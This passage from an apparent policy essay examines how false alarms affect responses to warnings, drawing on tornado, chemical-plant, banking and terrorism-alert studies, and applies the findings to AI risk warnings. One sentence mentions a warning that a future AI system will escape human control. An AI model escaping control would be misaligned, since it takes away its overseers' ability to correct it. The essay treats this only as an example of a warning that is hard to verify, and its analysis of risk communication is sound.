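In the group with many misses, about 81% of warnings were false, compared with about 58% in the group with many false alarms. Yet the group with many misses offered more after a warning. Its members saw between one and two warnings each on average, so they had experienced only about one false alarm each, as had the group with true probabilities. They had learned mainly that their forecasts were too reassuring. A high false alarm ratio therefore doesn't discourage people by itself. People seem to react to how many false alarms they have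 experienced, and to whether the forecaster usually errs toward alarm or toward calm.

The group with many false alarms had about three more of them than the group with true probabilities, so each extra false alarm reduced people's offers by roughly 2.4%. The earlier calculation of the harm from lost credibility assumed a fall of ten percentage points. If 2.4 points is more accurate and the damage still lasts 30 years, one miss is as bad as about 58 false alarms instead of 25.

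It is less clear how long the damage lasts. Hembach-Stunden and colleagues found that false alarms in the first three rounds affected people's final decisions about as much as those in the last three, while misses mattered more when they were recent. But the game took only about ten minutes, so we can't infer from it whether people would remember a false alarm for a few years or for decades.

### When people can check the alarm

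The largest cry-wolf effects come from research on machine alarms. In *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014), students in Berlin ran a simulated chemical plant while also doing arithmetic. A red light came on when the control system judged a container faulty, and the students could send the container back or let it pass. The share of alarms that were real ranged from 10% to 90% across groups.

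In the first experiment, the students couldn't check whether an alarm was real. When at least 70% of alarms were real, they responded to nearly all of them. When only 10% were real, they eventually responded to about 16%. Of the 35 students whose alarms were real half the time or less, 16 ignored more than 90% of their alarms.

Ignoring the alarms was often sensible. The students gained two points for a correct decision and lost two for a wrong one, so a needless response lost them as many points as a missed fault. When nine alarms in ten were false, someone who ignored them all would be right 90% of the time. The students who ignored such alarms were applying the cost-loss rule, but anyone who did the same in a real plant, where a missed fault could kill people, would be giving missed faults too little weight.

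In the second experiment, students could check the raw data before deciding, which took about eight seconds, and the cry-wolf effect almost disappeared. Of the 32 students whose alarms were real only 10% or 30% of the time, just two ignored more than half of them. The others checked nearly every alarm, even when nine in ten were false. When Manzey and colleagues made checking take about 14 seconds, only three of 60 students ignored more than 80% of their alarms.

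But among students whose alarms were mostly unreliable, those who could check them completed about 19% less of their arithmetic than those who couldn't. A fourth experiment showed that the benefit of checking also depended on how much other work the students had, so checks are useful only if people have time to make them.

Carnation, a small town in Washington State, lies below a dam whose warning siren has gone off by mistake. In Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms*, a resident says that if the siren sounded again she would wait and try to find out whether it was real, though she adds that this is probably the wrong decision. The mayor drives to the evacuation site each time and finds that "nobody's coming up". It isn't clear how much of this the false alarms caused, since nobody seems to have counted how many people would have come the first time. But the students did what the resident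 plans to do, and 55% of the people Lim and colleagues surveyed also said that after a false alarm they would look for more information before acting. People who have stopped trusting an alarm may still respond, but slowly, which could be fatal below a failing dam even though it does little harm with a seasonal forecast.

### Why the results differ

The frequency of false alarms explains part of the disagreement. Getty and colleagues found that people responded quickly to automated alarms when at least 39% were real but slowly when only 25% were. The students in Berlin also changed their behaviour sharply between alarms that were real 50% of the time and 70% of the time. If people respond normally until too many alarms are false and then mostly stop responding, a study that compares bad warnings with slightly worse ones could find a large effect or none, depending on where its warnings fall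 relative to that point.

The studies also differed in how many alarms each person experienced. The students saw dozens within an hour. The counties in Lim and colleagues' surveys had about 13 tornado warnings in five years, and some residents would have missed a few of them. Tornado warnings may be too infrequent for most people to learn how reliable they are.

The burden of responding should also matter. Under the cost-loss rule, a person should tolerate many false alarms if sheltering takes 20 minutes, but few if it means losing a week's wages. There is little evidence that people behave this way. None of the experiments described here varied the burden of protection between groups to see whether it changed the cry-wolf effect, and the hurricane research found little effect where the burden was high.

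People may also forgive a false alarm if they know the reason for it. When Trainor and colleagues asked people what a false alarm was, 41% described a reasonable warning about a storm that then changed or weakened. Another 35% described a warning without good cause, and a few of them said that forecasters had lied. Trainor and colleagues found no significant difference in the precautions the two groups took. Explaining a false alarm is still worth doing because it takes little effort, but these data don't show that it restores people's willingness to act.

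Misses can also damage trust, so a warner who stays silent to protect their credibility may lose it anyway. Ripberger and colleagues found that people who thought the weather service often missed tornadoes trusted it less. In the Berlin experiments, a green light marked the containers that the system judged sound. When students could check the containers, they checked noticeably more of the green-lit ones if 93% of those were sound than if 98% were. Manzey and colleagues suggest that a few misses may affect people more than a similar number of false alarms.

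However, people who lose trust after a miss sometimes take more precautions. The players who had seen many misses trusted their forecasts less and spent more on protection. Ripberger and colleagues found the opposite for tornadoes, but they asked about imaginary warnings, while the players had money at stake.

### Warnings about technology

Warnings about dangerous technologies are much rarer than tornado warnings, and each one tends to concern something new. Most people will hear too few for the slow learning in these experiments to happen. If each false alarm reduces the response by only about 2%, one or two mistaken warnings about AI should do little to weaken the response to the next one.

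A famous false alarm may do more damage than that, because people hear about it repeatedly. Hardly anyone wasted money on precautions against GPT-2. People know about the episode from others, who often attach to it a phrase that OpenAI never used. With tornadoes, people's beliefs about false alarms were badly wrong but didn't seem to affect their behaviour, perhaps because they could also see the sky. With technology they have little else to go on, so an inaccurate story about a past warning could matter more than the warning itself.

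Warnings about AI also come from many people, whereas in the experiments one computer or one forecasting model produced all the alarms, so participants knew which source had been wrong. The experiments did not test whether a false alarm from an AI company would reduce trust in that company alone or in everyone who warns about AI, including scientists who never agreed with the alarm.

Politicians and journalists, rather than householders, decide how much attention most of these warnings get. A minister who orders a precaution spends mostly other people's money but may be personally ridiculed if nothing happens, as Roselyne Bachelot was in France after 2009. That could make officials more sensitive to false alarms than the people in these studies, who risked only a few pounds or an evening spent in the basement.

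Officials and journalists can sometimes check a warning, though, and the Berlin experiments suggest that this could matter a lot. For example, programmers could inspect the software flaws that Claude Mythos Preview had found, but there is much less to inspect when the warning is that some future system will escape human control. People will probably judge that kind of warning more by the warner's past record, so a false alarm will do more harm. Even when a warning can be checked, a reporter with an hour to write the story may not check it.

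The millennium bug and the 2009 flu pandemic provide only anecdotes about whether a warning people consider false weakens later ones. The American warnings before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 might be a better case. Officials in other governments could say whether the mistaken warnings about Iraq in 2003 had influenced their response, and written records might confirm their accounts.

An experiment would be quicker. Researchers could show several thousand people the same new warning about an AI model, after telling some of them about an earlier false alarm from the same company, some about one from a different company, and some about a danger that nobody had warned of. Participants would then say how long they would support delaying the model's release. Comparing the groups would show how much a false alarm shortens the delay people support, whether it also weakens other companies' warnings,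 and whether a miss lengthens the delay. Including journalists and legislators' staff would show whether they react as the public does. Asking the same people about another warning a year later would begin to show how quickly the effect fades, which matters most when estimating the harm from lost credibility.

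## Why do some people keep quiet and others warn too much?

Whether people warn others depends partly on what happens to them if they are wrong. A scientist who raises a speculative danger may look foolish, but if she keeps it to herself, usually nobody will find out. A bank that overlooks a criminal payment may face a large fine, but it loses almost nothing by reporting an innocent one. We should therefore expect the scientist to warn too little and the bank to warn too much.

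### Fear of looking alarmist

*Crying wolf* (Caviola, Coleman and colleagues, 2024) reports ten studies with 5,342 participants on why people hesitate to warn. In one study, 397 Americans imagined being experts who saw a 5% chance that a dangerous new virus would emerge within three years. They could recommend spending $10 billion on a vaccine that would prevent all the harm. Without the vaccine, the virus would kill millions if it emerged, but the money would be wasted if it didn't.

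Half of the participants learned that their names would be public, and the other half that they would stay anonymous. The public group was less willing to warn, averaging 4.56 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 5.25 for the anonymous group. It was also more worried about blame, averaging 4.12 compared with 2.90. Yet the warning was clearly worth giving. If the virus would kill two million people, a 5% chance means 100,000 expected deaths, so the vaccine would cost about $100,000 per life saved.

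Other studies compared an unlikely but severe danger with a likely but smaller one. One group imagined a storm that was either 1% likely to kill 100 million people or 99% likely to kill one million, which makes the expected deaths about equal. They could give up a quarter of a month's income to warn anonymously. Elected local policymakers imagined writing a newspaper article about either a 1% chance of losing $100 million in revenue or a 99% chance of losing $1 million. AI researchers considered two risks from AI that were equally important to prepare for.

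| Participants | Average score for | Unlikely, severe danger | Likely, smaller danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 539 Americans | Willingness to pay for anonymity | 3.67 | 3.24 |
| The same 539 | Fear of blame | 4.39 | 3.65 |
| 498 policymakers | Preference for signing the article (1 to 5) | 3.87 | 4.14 |
| 500 AI researchers | Worry about criticism | 3.56 | 2.96 |

All the differences are in the same direction, but several are small. The average policymaker leaned towards signing even the article about the unlikely loss, and in the virus study the average participant leaned towards warning even in public. Most of the studies used imagined scenarios, so participants weren't risking a job or a friendship. Real pressure could be much stronger, or people might be braver when real lives depend on them.

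The loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986 shows how pressure can lead people to override a warning. In *Big bang, low bar* (2024), the philosopher Huw Price recounts how engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the booster rockets, warned the day before launch that cold could make the seals fail. Their managers at first agreed and recommended a delay, but they overruled the engineers after a NASA official said he was "appalled" by the recommendation. The shuttle exploded after launch, killing all seven people on board.

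### Outcome bias

People who fear blame for a false alarm are right to expect it, because people tend to judge a decision by its result, a habit called outcome bias. For example, a bet that pays $10 if a die shows a four and costs $1 otherwise is worth 83 cents on average, but it loses five times in six, and a loser may wish he had refused it. Caviola and colleagues found that people considered a decision to warn less justified if the danger then failed to appear. Judges and lawyers showed the same bias.

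Listeners can reasonably judge a warner partly by the outcome, because they rarely know how good the warner's evidence was. But when the danger was unlikely, the fact that nothing happened is very weak evidence against the warner. Suppose a listener thinks a warner who gave a 5% chance of disaster is equally likely to be careful and correct about that chance, or an alarmist who invented the danger. If nothing happens, the listener should lower the chance that the warner is careful only from 50% to 49%. If the warner had claimed a 90% chance, it should fall to 9%. Most of the blame after a 5% warning is therefore bias, but much of the blame after a 90% warning is deserved.

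This may explain why stating the odds helps. When a danger didn't arrive, people trusted the warner more and blamed them less if the warner had said beforehand that it was unlikely. But admitting uncertainty can also draw criticism. In *Good intentions, unintended consequences* (2024), a set of interviews with forecasters, one participant describes the worry that an honest but wide range will lead people to say that public health experts "don't know what's going on". Another says that forecasters who turn out to be right may be accused of causing the event.

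People are also more willing to warn when there is objective evidence, such as an asteroid that anyone can see, and when others have already warned. Caviola and colleagues used a simulation to show that one warning can set off many. Suppose five experts are worried. The first would speak alone, the second only after one colleague had spoken, the third only after two, and so on. All five will speak, but if the first is absent, none of them will. The number of people warning is therefore a poor measure of how many are worried.

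The expert most willing to warn may also be the one who most overestimates the risk. If ten experts estimate a risk and their errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the highest estimate will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations too high. If the expert with that estimate speaks first and the others join in, the exaggerated figure may become the best known. Fear of standing out can also keep doubters quiet, which may be why no scientist objected to President Ford's swine flu plan in 1976.

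### A warner's personal threshold

The cost-loss rule says when a warning is worth acting on, but warners also have their own gains and losses to consider. Lukyanov and Vlasova (2025), in *Reputational Conservatism in Expert Advice*, model an expert who can recommend a safe course, which never reveals whether the expert was right, or a risky one, which does. Keeping quiet about a danger is like the safe course if nobody will know that the expert was worried. Their model leaves out any punishment for silence, but it is easy to add. A self-interested person will then warn if

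p > F ÷ (F + G + M),

where p is the probability of the danger, F is what the warner loses from a false alarm, G is what they gain from a hit, and M is what they lose from a miss.

If people lose nothing by staying silent, and gain as much credit for a correct warning as they lose for a false alarm, they benefit from warning only when the danger is more than 50% likely. For a 5% danger to be worth warning about, they would have to gain 19 times as much credit for a correct warning as they lose for a false alarm. That seems unlikely, especially since people who help to avert a danger often get little credit for it.

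Lukyanov and Vlasova also show that respected experts demand stronger evidence than junior ones before warning if visible failures hurt more as an expert's standing rises and successes don't help enough to compensate. A newcomer who would lose 1 unit of reputation if wrong and gain 3 if right warns when her chance of being right is above 25%. For a famous colleague who would lose 3 or gain 1, the threshold is 75%. The result can reverse when the condition on failures and successes doesn't hold, for instance if a professor with a secure job could survive a mistake that would end a junior researcher's career.

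### Price's reputation trap

Scientists can also lose standing just by looking into an unlikely danger. In 2012, while planning what became Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, Price told the astronomer Martin Rees that some of the subjects they wanted to study seemed "a bit flakey" to other people. Rees replied that this was why the project mattered. The founders hoped Cambridge's name would make the subjects more respectable.

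Price (2022), in *Risk and Scientific Reputation*, describes a "reputation trap" around the study of catastrophic risks. New technologies offer little data about catastrophe, so anyone who studies the subject has to speculate. Colleagues distrust speculation and think less of people who do it. Capable scientists therefore stay away, and the rest of the profession ignores those who remain, however good their evidence. A real danger could be neglected for years. Price thinks science should make more room for its mavericks, because investigating a danger takes few resources and overlooking one could kill millions of people.

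Price's main example concerns a possible benefit, not a danger. In 1989 two chemists announced that they had produced nuclear fusion on a tabletop, which promised almost unlimited clean energy. Most laboratories that tried to repeat the result failed, and "cold fusion" fell into disrepute. Price says scientists have reasoned in a circle since then, ignoring later positive results on the grounds that the early failures discredited the subject.

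Cold fusion is an awkward example because the people in the trap have not yet been vindicated. In 2015 Price was following Andrea Rossi, an engineer who claimed to have a working reactor, and suspected that the field would soon be mainstream. A year-long test did not convince Rossi's backers, who refused to pay him $89 million. He sued them, and they settled in 2017. Price went to a demonstration that year and was unimpressed. In *Gatekeeping*, Messinger, Metzler and Price (2026) report government funding in America and Europe but claim only a "modest renaissance".

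One disappointing reactor doesn't refute the argument, since a policy of checking unlikely claims will mostly find nothing. The cost of checking them all is a more serious problem. Why Evolution Is True's *Cold fusion back in the spotlight (courtesy of Templeton)* (2015) likens cold fusion's reputation to that of alien abductions and Bigfoot. If 1,000 such claims cost $1 million each to check and one is true, that one must be worth more than $1 billion to justify the checking. A pandemic warning would easily pass this test, but so would any crank's claim about the end of the world. Scientists need some way to choose which claims to check, and reputation is a crude but cheap one. Price accepts that reputation traps are useful in general, and isn't sure how to relax them without letting through too many bad claims.

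Exclusion can also make a field deserve its bad reputation. Messinger and colleagues quote the physicist David Goodstein, who had friends on both sides of the cold fusion dispute and saw that cold fusion researchers avoided criticising one another for fear of helping their opponents. He wrote that "crackpots flourish" under those conditions. This supports Price's view that exclusion does damage, but it also gives outsiders a good reason to distrust the field's results.

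Much of Price's evidence is personal, and it is hard to tell how many scientists have avoided studying a catastrophe to protect their reputations. The campaign group PauseAI quotes the AI researcher Jeff Clune as saying it was "almost dangerous from a career perspective to admit you were worried" about AI. But that pressure seems to have eased. In 2024 Price objected to an editorial in *Nature* that had dismissed worries about AI as "fearmongering", pointing out that some of the field's leading scientists shared them. He argued that anyone who wants to set aside a possible catastrophe needs far stronger evidence than someone who wants to study it. He is right about what deserves attention, but his argument doesn't show that the danger is likely or that a drastic response would be wise.

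### When the law punishes only misses

American banks must tell the government about payments they find suspicious. The government can fine a bank for failing to report a payment that turns out to be money laundering, but not for reporting an innocent one. Takáts (2006) shows in *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* how this can make the reports useless. His model assumes that a short report can't convey how strongly the bank suspects a payment, so investigators learn only whether the bank filed one.

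Suppose 100 of 10,000 payments are money laundering, the bank's checks correctly classify 90% of the laundering payments and 90% of the legitimate ones, and the government has time for 1,000 investigations.

| What the bank reports | Number of reports | Share that are laundering | Cases the government finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | – | 10 |
| Payments that fail its checks | 1,080 | 8.3% | 83 |
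| Every payment | 10,000 | 1% | 10 |

Heavy fines can make it cheapest for a bank to report every payment, even though this helps no more than reporting none. A payment that passes the checks has about a 0.11% chance of being laundering. If the government would discover one in ten of the cases the bank failed to report, and a report costs $100 to file, any fine above about $890,000 makes it cheaper for the bank to report even payments that look innocent.

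If the fine is too small, though, the bank won't check its payments at all. As the fine grows, prosecutions therefore rise at first and then fall. Takáts calls this the "Information Laffer curve", after the idea that very high tax rates can reduce tax revenue. He recommends moderate fines and a fee for each report, so that false alarms also cost the bank money. He also finds that fines should be lower for more harmful crimes. The government will investigate those harder, which already makes a bank more likely to be fined for a miss.

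American data fit the model. Fines rose about sixfold between 1996 and 2001. Reports from banks and similar institutions grew by about 20,000 a year from 1997 to 2000 and by about 45,000 a year from 2001 to 2004. Prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined. The agency that receives the reports complained that banks were filing them defensively. But the decline in prosecutions could have other causes, such as a change in prosecutors' priorities after the attacks of September 2001.

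Evidence from Italy gives more support for putting pressure on banks. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) found that inspections led banks to file more reports, and not only low-quality ones. This fits the model if Italian banks had been reporting too little, but almost any result would fit unless someone says in advance where the curve peaks.

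Takáts expects the same problem with product labels and company accounts, where leaving out a warning can lead to a lawsuit and adding a needless one rarely does. The average annual report of a large American company grew from 16 pages in 1950 to 126 in 2000. *What Corporate America Fears About AI* (Lee, Ryan and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than 70% of the companies in the S&P 500 index now list AI as a risk, up from 12% two years earlier. Some of the increase is probably legal caution, but the companies also use AI much more than they did.

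An official whom the public blames only for misses is in the same position as the bank. Their safest policy is to warn about everything, because whatever happens, a memo will show that they mentioned it. These warnings do less damage if each states a probability, because listeners can then rank them, though officials might exaggerate the probabilities too. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (2026) points out that caution doesn't require exaggeration, because a cautious person can take precautions based on an accurate estimate. It suggests that experts who overstate risks are mainly protecting themselves.

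### People who gain from alarm

Some people profit from false alarms. This makes F negative in the formula, so they have a reason to warn however small the danger is. Consultants made money from the millennium bug, critics accuse AI companies of warning for publicity, and campaign groups can raise more money when people are frightened. But a company has a reason to keep quiet if the danger comes from something it already sells, because a warning will lose it customers.

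Even unselfish experts may have a reason to exaggerate. A factory owner might cut pollution only if the chance of serious damage were above 20%, because other people would suffer most of it. An expert who cares about everyone might want the owner to act at 2%, and so be tempted to call a 5% risk 25%. If the owner knows this, he will discount whatever the expert says, even when it is true. *Communication Failure* (Colo and Pommey, 2026) argues that strategic problems in communicating about shared risks might explain why years of scientific reports have failed to create enough awareness of climate change.

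Others may exaggerate without any motive. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) notes that people who expect a catastrophe from one technology tend to expect one from others that seem unrelated, which suggests a general temperament. Pessimists may be more likely to become experts on catastrophe, and they seldom get feedback on their forecasts. Superforecasters get regular feedback, but on ordinary questions, and they have badly underestimated recent progress in AI. So when the two groups disagree, we can't assume that the experts are wrong.

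### Which pressure is stronger?

| Who | Cost of a false alarm to them | Cost of silence to them if the danger comes | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lone expert on a speculative danger | Reputation | Usually nothing | Too quiet |
| A bank or company with a legal duty to warn | Almost nothing | Fines or lawsuits | Too many warnings |
| A company whose current product may be harmful | Sales | Lawsuits, perhaps years later | Too quiet |
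| A campaigner, or a seller of protection | Little, and the alarm may bring in money | Little | Too many warnings |
| An official in charge | Ridicule or dismissal | Blame or dismissal | Either |

The evidence is best for lone experts and banks, and the other rows rest mostly on reasoning from incentives. Officials are the hardest group to classify as too quiet or too quick to warn. David Sencer lost his job after the 1976 swine flu programme, and an Italian official was convicted after the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake. Recent events probably matter a great deal. *High impact low probability events*, a review of research on rare disasters, describes how people neglect such dangers beforehand and overestimate them after a catastrophe. Officials may therefore suffer more for a false alarm in quiet years and more for a miss just after a disaster.

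Researchers could compare the fear of looking alarmist with the fear of being blamed for silence by repeating the virus study and telling some participants that a later inquiry would reveal whether they had kept quiet. If those participants were as willing to warn in public as others were anonymously, the two fears would be about equally strong.

### How to discount a warning

A listener can't assume the two pressures cancel out. The weight of a warning depends on how much more likely the speaker would be to give it if the danger were real than if it weren't. Suppose the listener initially thinks there is a 1% chance that a danger is real, then hears a warning from either an eager seller or a reluctant expert.

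| | Warns if the danger is real | Warns if it isn't | Chance it is real after a warning | Chance it is real after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eager seller | 99% | 90% | 1.1% | 0.1% |
| Reluctant expert | 30% | 1% | 23% | 0.7% |

The listener should worry a great deal when the expert warns, but hardly at all when the seller does. The expert's silence is only slightly reassuring, less so than the seller's. Similarly, a company is more believable when it says its own product is dangerous than when it says so about a competitor's.

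These figures apply to a warning that the listener must take on trust. If the seller offers results from a test that anyone can repeat, the motive matters much less. The number of people giving a warning can also mislead. A hundred scientists who sign a letter after a famous colleague does provide less evidence than a hundred who reached the same view separately, because some may have been waiting until it was safe to sign and others may just be following the colleague.

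## How can warnings be designed so that errors cost less?

People who issue warnings will always make some mistakes, but the form of the warning can make each mistake less harmful. Stating a probability has the best evidence behind it. For new technologies, starting with inexpensive, reversible steps is probably the most useful design, although it fails if most of the harm occurs before anyone notices a sign of danger.

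### Stating a probability

Richardson's rain forecasts showed that people with different cost-loss ratios gain more from a probability than from a yes-or-no warning. A retired couple with a basement can shelter when the chance of a tornado is 10%, while a surgeon in the middle of an operation can wait until it reaches 60%. People in the road-salting experiment made better decisions when they saw the probability. *Lives Saved versus Time Lost* (Ugarov, 2023) estimates that putting probabilities in tornado warnings would save the United States $76 million to $139 million a year.

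Ugarov surveyed people by post in 20 tornado-prone states, asking what they would do if they were at home at 7 p.m. and faced different probabilities of a tornado within ten miles. About 60% said they would take some precaution at a probability of 20%, which is lower than the roughly 35% implied by a present-day warning. Ugarov then simulated the forecasts that meteorologists would issue if their skill stayed the same. Most of the forecast probabilities were low, and only 2.5% were above 50%. Ugarov valued each death at $11.13 million and each injury at a hundredth of that, and used two different methods to value the time people spend sheltering.

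| Per year | No warnings | Present warnings | Warnings with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 68.5 | 49.6 | 42.4 |
| Cost of deaths and injuries | $872 million | $620 million | $535 million |
| Cost of time, if everyone's is worth $9.80 an hour | 0 | $157 million | $165 million |
| Cost of time, if its value varies between people | 0 | $112 million | $58 million |

The first way of valuing time gives a saving of $76 million and the second $139 million. The second is larger because people with the most to lose by stopping work would wait for a higher probability.

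Nearly all of the estimated saving on casualties comes from fewer deaths, which is the weakest part of the estimate. Ugarov assumes that present warnings reduce both deaths and injuries by 35%, but the study behind that figure found an effect only on injuries, perhaps because there were too few deaths to detect one. Ugarov also assumes that people who say they would look for more information would reach shelter in time. After a 1999 tornado in Oklahoma City, almost 90% of the residents surveyed in its path said they had sheltered or left, but the survey could not include people the tornado had killed.

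Much of the benefit of probabilistic warnings would come from warning people at lower probabilities than forecasters do now. A yes-or-no warning with a lower threshold might save some of the same lives, though it would waste more people's time. But people may respond poorly to low probabilities. *The impact of probabilistic tornado warnings on risk perceptions and responses* compared five ways of showing probabilities with the present warning. Showing probabilities improved understanding and trust, but people made fewer correct decisions about sheltering when the probability was low, and colours misled some of them.

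Howard, Klockow-McClain and colleagues (2021), in *Firm Behavior in the Face of Severe Weather*, surveyed nearly 500 firms around Dallas and estimated that businesses would save billions of dollars a year. Ugarov objects that they assumed every probability would be forecast equally often, which would require far more confident forecasts than meteorologists can make.

Forecasters can also waste less of the public's time by warning fewer people. *The Time Cost of Tornado Warnings and the Savings with Storm-Based Warnings* values the hours Americans spent under tornado warnings between 1996 and 2004 at $2.7 billion a year. Those warnings covered whole counties. Since 2007 forecasters have drawn warnings around the storm instead, which the paper estimates would shrink the warned area by 70–75%. The saving is smaller than these figures suggest, because many people in a warned county carry on as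 normal.

All of this depends on the probabilities being roughly right, which is much harder to check for an engineered virus than for a tornado.

### Graded levels

Graded levels give more information than a single alarm and are simpler than a numerical estimate. In March 2002 the US government introduced a terrorism alert with five colours, from green for low risk to red for severe. In 2007 the political scientists Shapiro and Cohen described how it had failed. The national level had never dropped below yellow, the middle colour, and had gone up to orange eight times, so for most Americans the scale had worked like a yes-or-no alarm.

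The US government never published what evidence would justify each colour in its terrorism alert system. The levels also combined the probability of an attack with its severity, so orange could mean a likely small attack or an unlikely enormous one, which call for different precautions. In 2003 surveys, 73% of Americans knew the current level, but only 9% had changed their routines because of the alerts. Police in Phoenix worked twelve-hour shifts during the first orange alert but not during later ones.

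Many people also suspected political motives. In February 2003, with war in Iraq approaching, officials lowered the level to yellow partly so that they could raise it again when the war began. By August 2004, 40% of the public thought the reasons for raising the level were at least partly political. None of the orange alerts ended because police had broken up a terrorist cell. Extra guards may have deterred attackers, so the alerts weren't necessarily false alarms, but how they ended gave the public no reason to trust the next one.

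According to the Homeland Security Advisory Council's *Summary of Teleconference Held on September 15, 2009* (2009), an official review found that the system had worked reasonably well for the emergency services, which had agreed with the government what to expect at each level. The public had no such agreement. The reviewers split evenly on whether to keep colours or other grades, but the emergency services' better experience suggests that the main fault was the lack of agreed actions, not the grades. Shapiro and Cohen wanted the government to negotiate the measures for each level with states and companies in advance. In France, each alert level requires particular measures, such as extra checks at public buildings. But Shapiro and Cohen found that American local officials had also been responding less over time, so the emergency services may not have been as satisfied as the reviewers thought.

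By April 2011, the US terrorism alert had not changed for nearly five years, staying at orange for aviation and yellow for everything else. The homeland security secretary, Janet Napolitano, told reporters that it had "faded in utility, except for late-night comics" (The Washington Times, 2011). She replaced it with a system of two levels, "elevated" and "imminent". According to the White House's *The New National Terrorism Advisory System* (2011), each alert would describe the threat, tell people what to do and give an end date.

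### Cheap steps first

People often respond to a warning in stages. About a third of the people Ugarov surveyed would look for more information before sheltering from a tornado. Governments can also respond in stages, by paying for a cheap precaution now and agreeing what sign would justify an expensive one. In 1976, for example, advisers could have recommended storing the swine flu vaccine and using it only if there was a second outbreak. OpenAI took a similar approach with GPT-2, releasing it in steps while watching for misuse.

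Suppose a danger has a 10% chance of being real and would do $100 million of damage. A full precaution costs $8 million and would prevent all of it. Doing nothing has an expected cost of $10 million, so acting now is worthwhile under the cost-loss rule.

Now suppose that officials can instead spend $1 million on monitoring and preparation, and act only if an agreed sign appears. The sign appears in 90% of cases where the danger is real and 10% of cases where it isn't, so the chance of seeing it is 18%. Officials then expect to pay

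- $1 million for monitoring and preparation,
- $1.44 million for the full precaution (18% of $8 million), and
- $1 million for a danger that comes without a sign (1% of $100 million).

The total is $3.44 million, so waiting is worth about $4.6 million compared with acting at once. But this assumes a late precaution works as well as an early one. If part of the damage happens before anyone can act on the sign, waiting is worth less.

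| Damage done before people can act on the sign | Expected cost of waiting | Value of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| None | $3.4 million | $4.6 million |
| 10% | $4.3 million | $3.7 million |
| 50% | $7.9 million | $0.1 million |
| 80% | $10.6 million | −$2.6 million |

Waiting is the worse choice here if the delay would let through more than about half of the damage. This limit also depends on how good the sign is, and would fall to about 18% if the sign appeared in only half of real cases.

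Waiting is a poor plan against an infection whose cases double every three days, because a two-week delay would mean about 25 times as many. It is also a poor plan if the first clear sign would be the catastrophe itself.

Officials should also ask which choice they can undo. A company that holds back an AI model can release it next month, but it can't recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. Holding the model back does leave customers without it in the meantime.

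The plan can also fail if nobody acts when the warning sign appears. Officials may find reasons to wait, or act as if the small initial precaution had dealt with the danger. Writing down the sign and who must respond to it makes inaction harder.

### Saying when a warning ends

The 2009 reviewers noticed that officials could easily raise the terrorism alert level but had no proper procedure for lowering it. They wanted to require anyone who favoured keeping it high to justify doing so. Under the replacement system, an alert lapses on its end date unless the homeland security secretary extends it, according to Sacramento County's *The National Terrorism Advisory System (NTAS)*. The secretary can also change or cancel it earlier, and must announce this through the same channels as the original alert.

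An end date suits a warning about a threat to a particular event. For a danger that may take years to appear, warners should also say what evidence would make them withdraw the warning. Suppose a warner thinks there is a 30% chance that a new technique lets amateurs make a dangerous virus. If the technique does, she expects an 80% chance of a worrying laboratory result within a year, compared with 10% if it doesn't. After a year without such a result, her estimate should fall to about 9%. If the proposed precaution is worthwhile only above 10%, she should then withdraw the warning. Publishing these figures at the start would prevent a later argument about whether a year without a worrying result counts as evidence.

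End dates have drawbacks. Attackers may wait for a warning to expire. The public may take an expired warning as an all-clear when it means only that the evidence has become weaker. Officials can renew an alert out of habit, so each renewal should come with new reasons. The colour-coded alert is an example of what can go wrong without an end date, but it had so many other faults that we can't tell how much an end date would have helped.

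### Explaining why nothing happened

In June 2026, officials in Wellington, New Zealand, ordered people to leave their coastal homes because very large waves were forecast. Hundreds left, but there was little damage, and journalists asked whether the warning had been an overreaction. In *As communities face more frequent hazard warnings, we need better systems*, Eaves, Dyer and Renwick point out that the waves did arrive, and one buoy recorded a height of about ten metres. Flooding also depends on the tide and the shape of the seabed, which forecasters can't model perfectly.

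Eaves and colleagues want officials to publish a review after each emergency, as California already requires. In a good review, officials would state whether there was no danger (as when Hawaii mistakenly sent an emergency alert in January 2018), a near miss (as in Wellington), or a danger that people averted.

Prepare Center's *False Alarms and Near Misses* tells warning agencies that people who understand why a false alarm happened will usually respond just as well next time. Trainor and colleagues' tornado survey doesn't justify that much confidence, but reviewing a false alarm can improve the next forecast even if it doesn't increase public trust.

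Agencies will be tempted to use reviews of their warnings to excuse themselves, so an outside reviewer should compare what happened with the original warning, including its probability and end date. Reviews should also cover misses and warnings that came true, so that the public doesn't hear explanations only after false alarms. Terrorism alerts are the hardest to review, because the best evidence for them may be secret.

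### Routine and anonymous warnings

Caviola and colleagues found in their virus study that people were more willing to warn when nobody would know their names. They suggest that institutions let experts warn anonymously while publishing their evidence, estimates and qualifications. They also suggest regularly asking experts to list every risk they see, however speculative, so that nobody has to risk looking alarmist by raising one unprompted.

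Anonymity makes it hard to hold a warner to account, because listeners can't check whether he has often been wrong before or whether he sells the remedy. If an anonymous channel were open to equal numbers of the eager sellers and reluctant experts described earlier, a warning from it would raise the probability that a danger is real from 1% to only 1.4%, compared with 23% for a warning from a known expert. Even if anonymity made the experts twice as likely to speak, whether or not the danger was real, the figure would be only 1.7%.

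A trusted office could check anonymous warners' qualifications and financial interests, then publish each warner's forecasts under a permanent pseudonym so that outsiders can score them. Somebody could still leak the names, and experts in a small field might recognise a colleague from the argument. Anonymity is therefore most useful when the warner offers evidence that others can check for themselves.

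Asking experts about dangers routinely keeps them more accountable, because they can answer under their own names without standing out. Their answers would also show when they considered a danger and decided not to raise the alarm, which researchers need to know to calculate a false alarm rate. The main risk is that the answers become a formality, like the long lists of risks in company accounts. Asking for probabilities and later scoring them against what happened would help prevent this.

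### The evidence dilemma

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments. AI improves quickly, but evidence about its risks emerges slowly. Governments that act too early may entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. The report doesn't recommend any particular policy.

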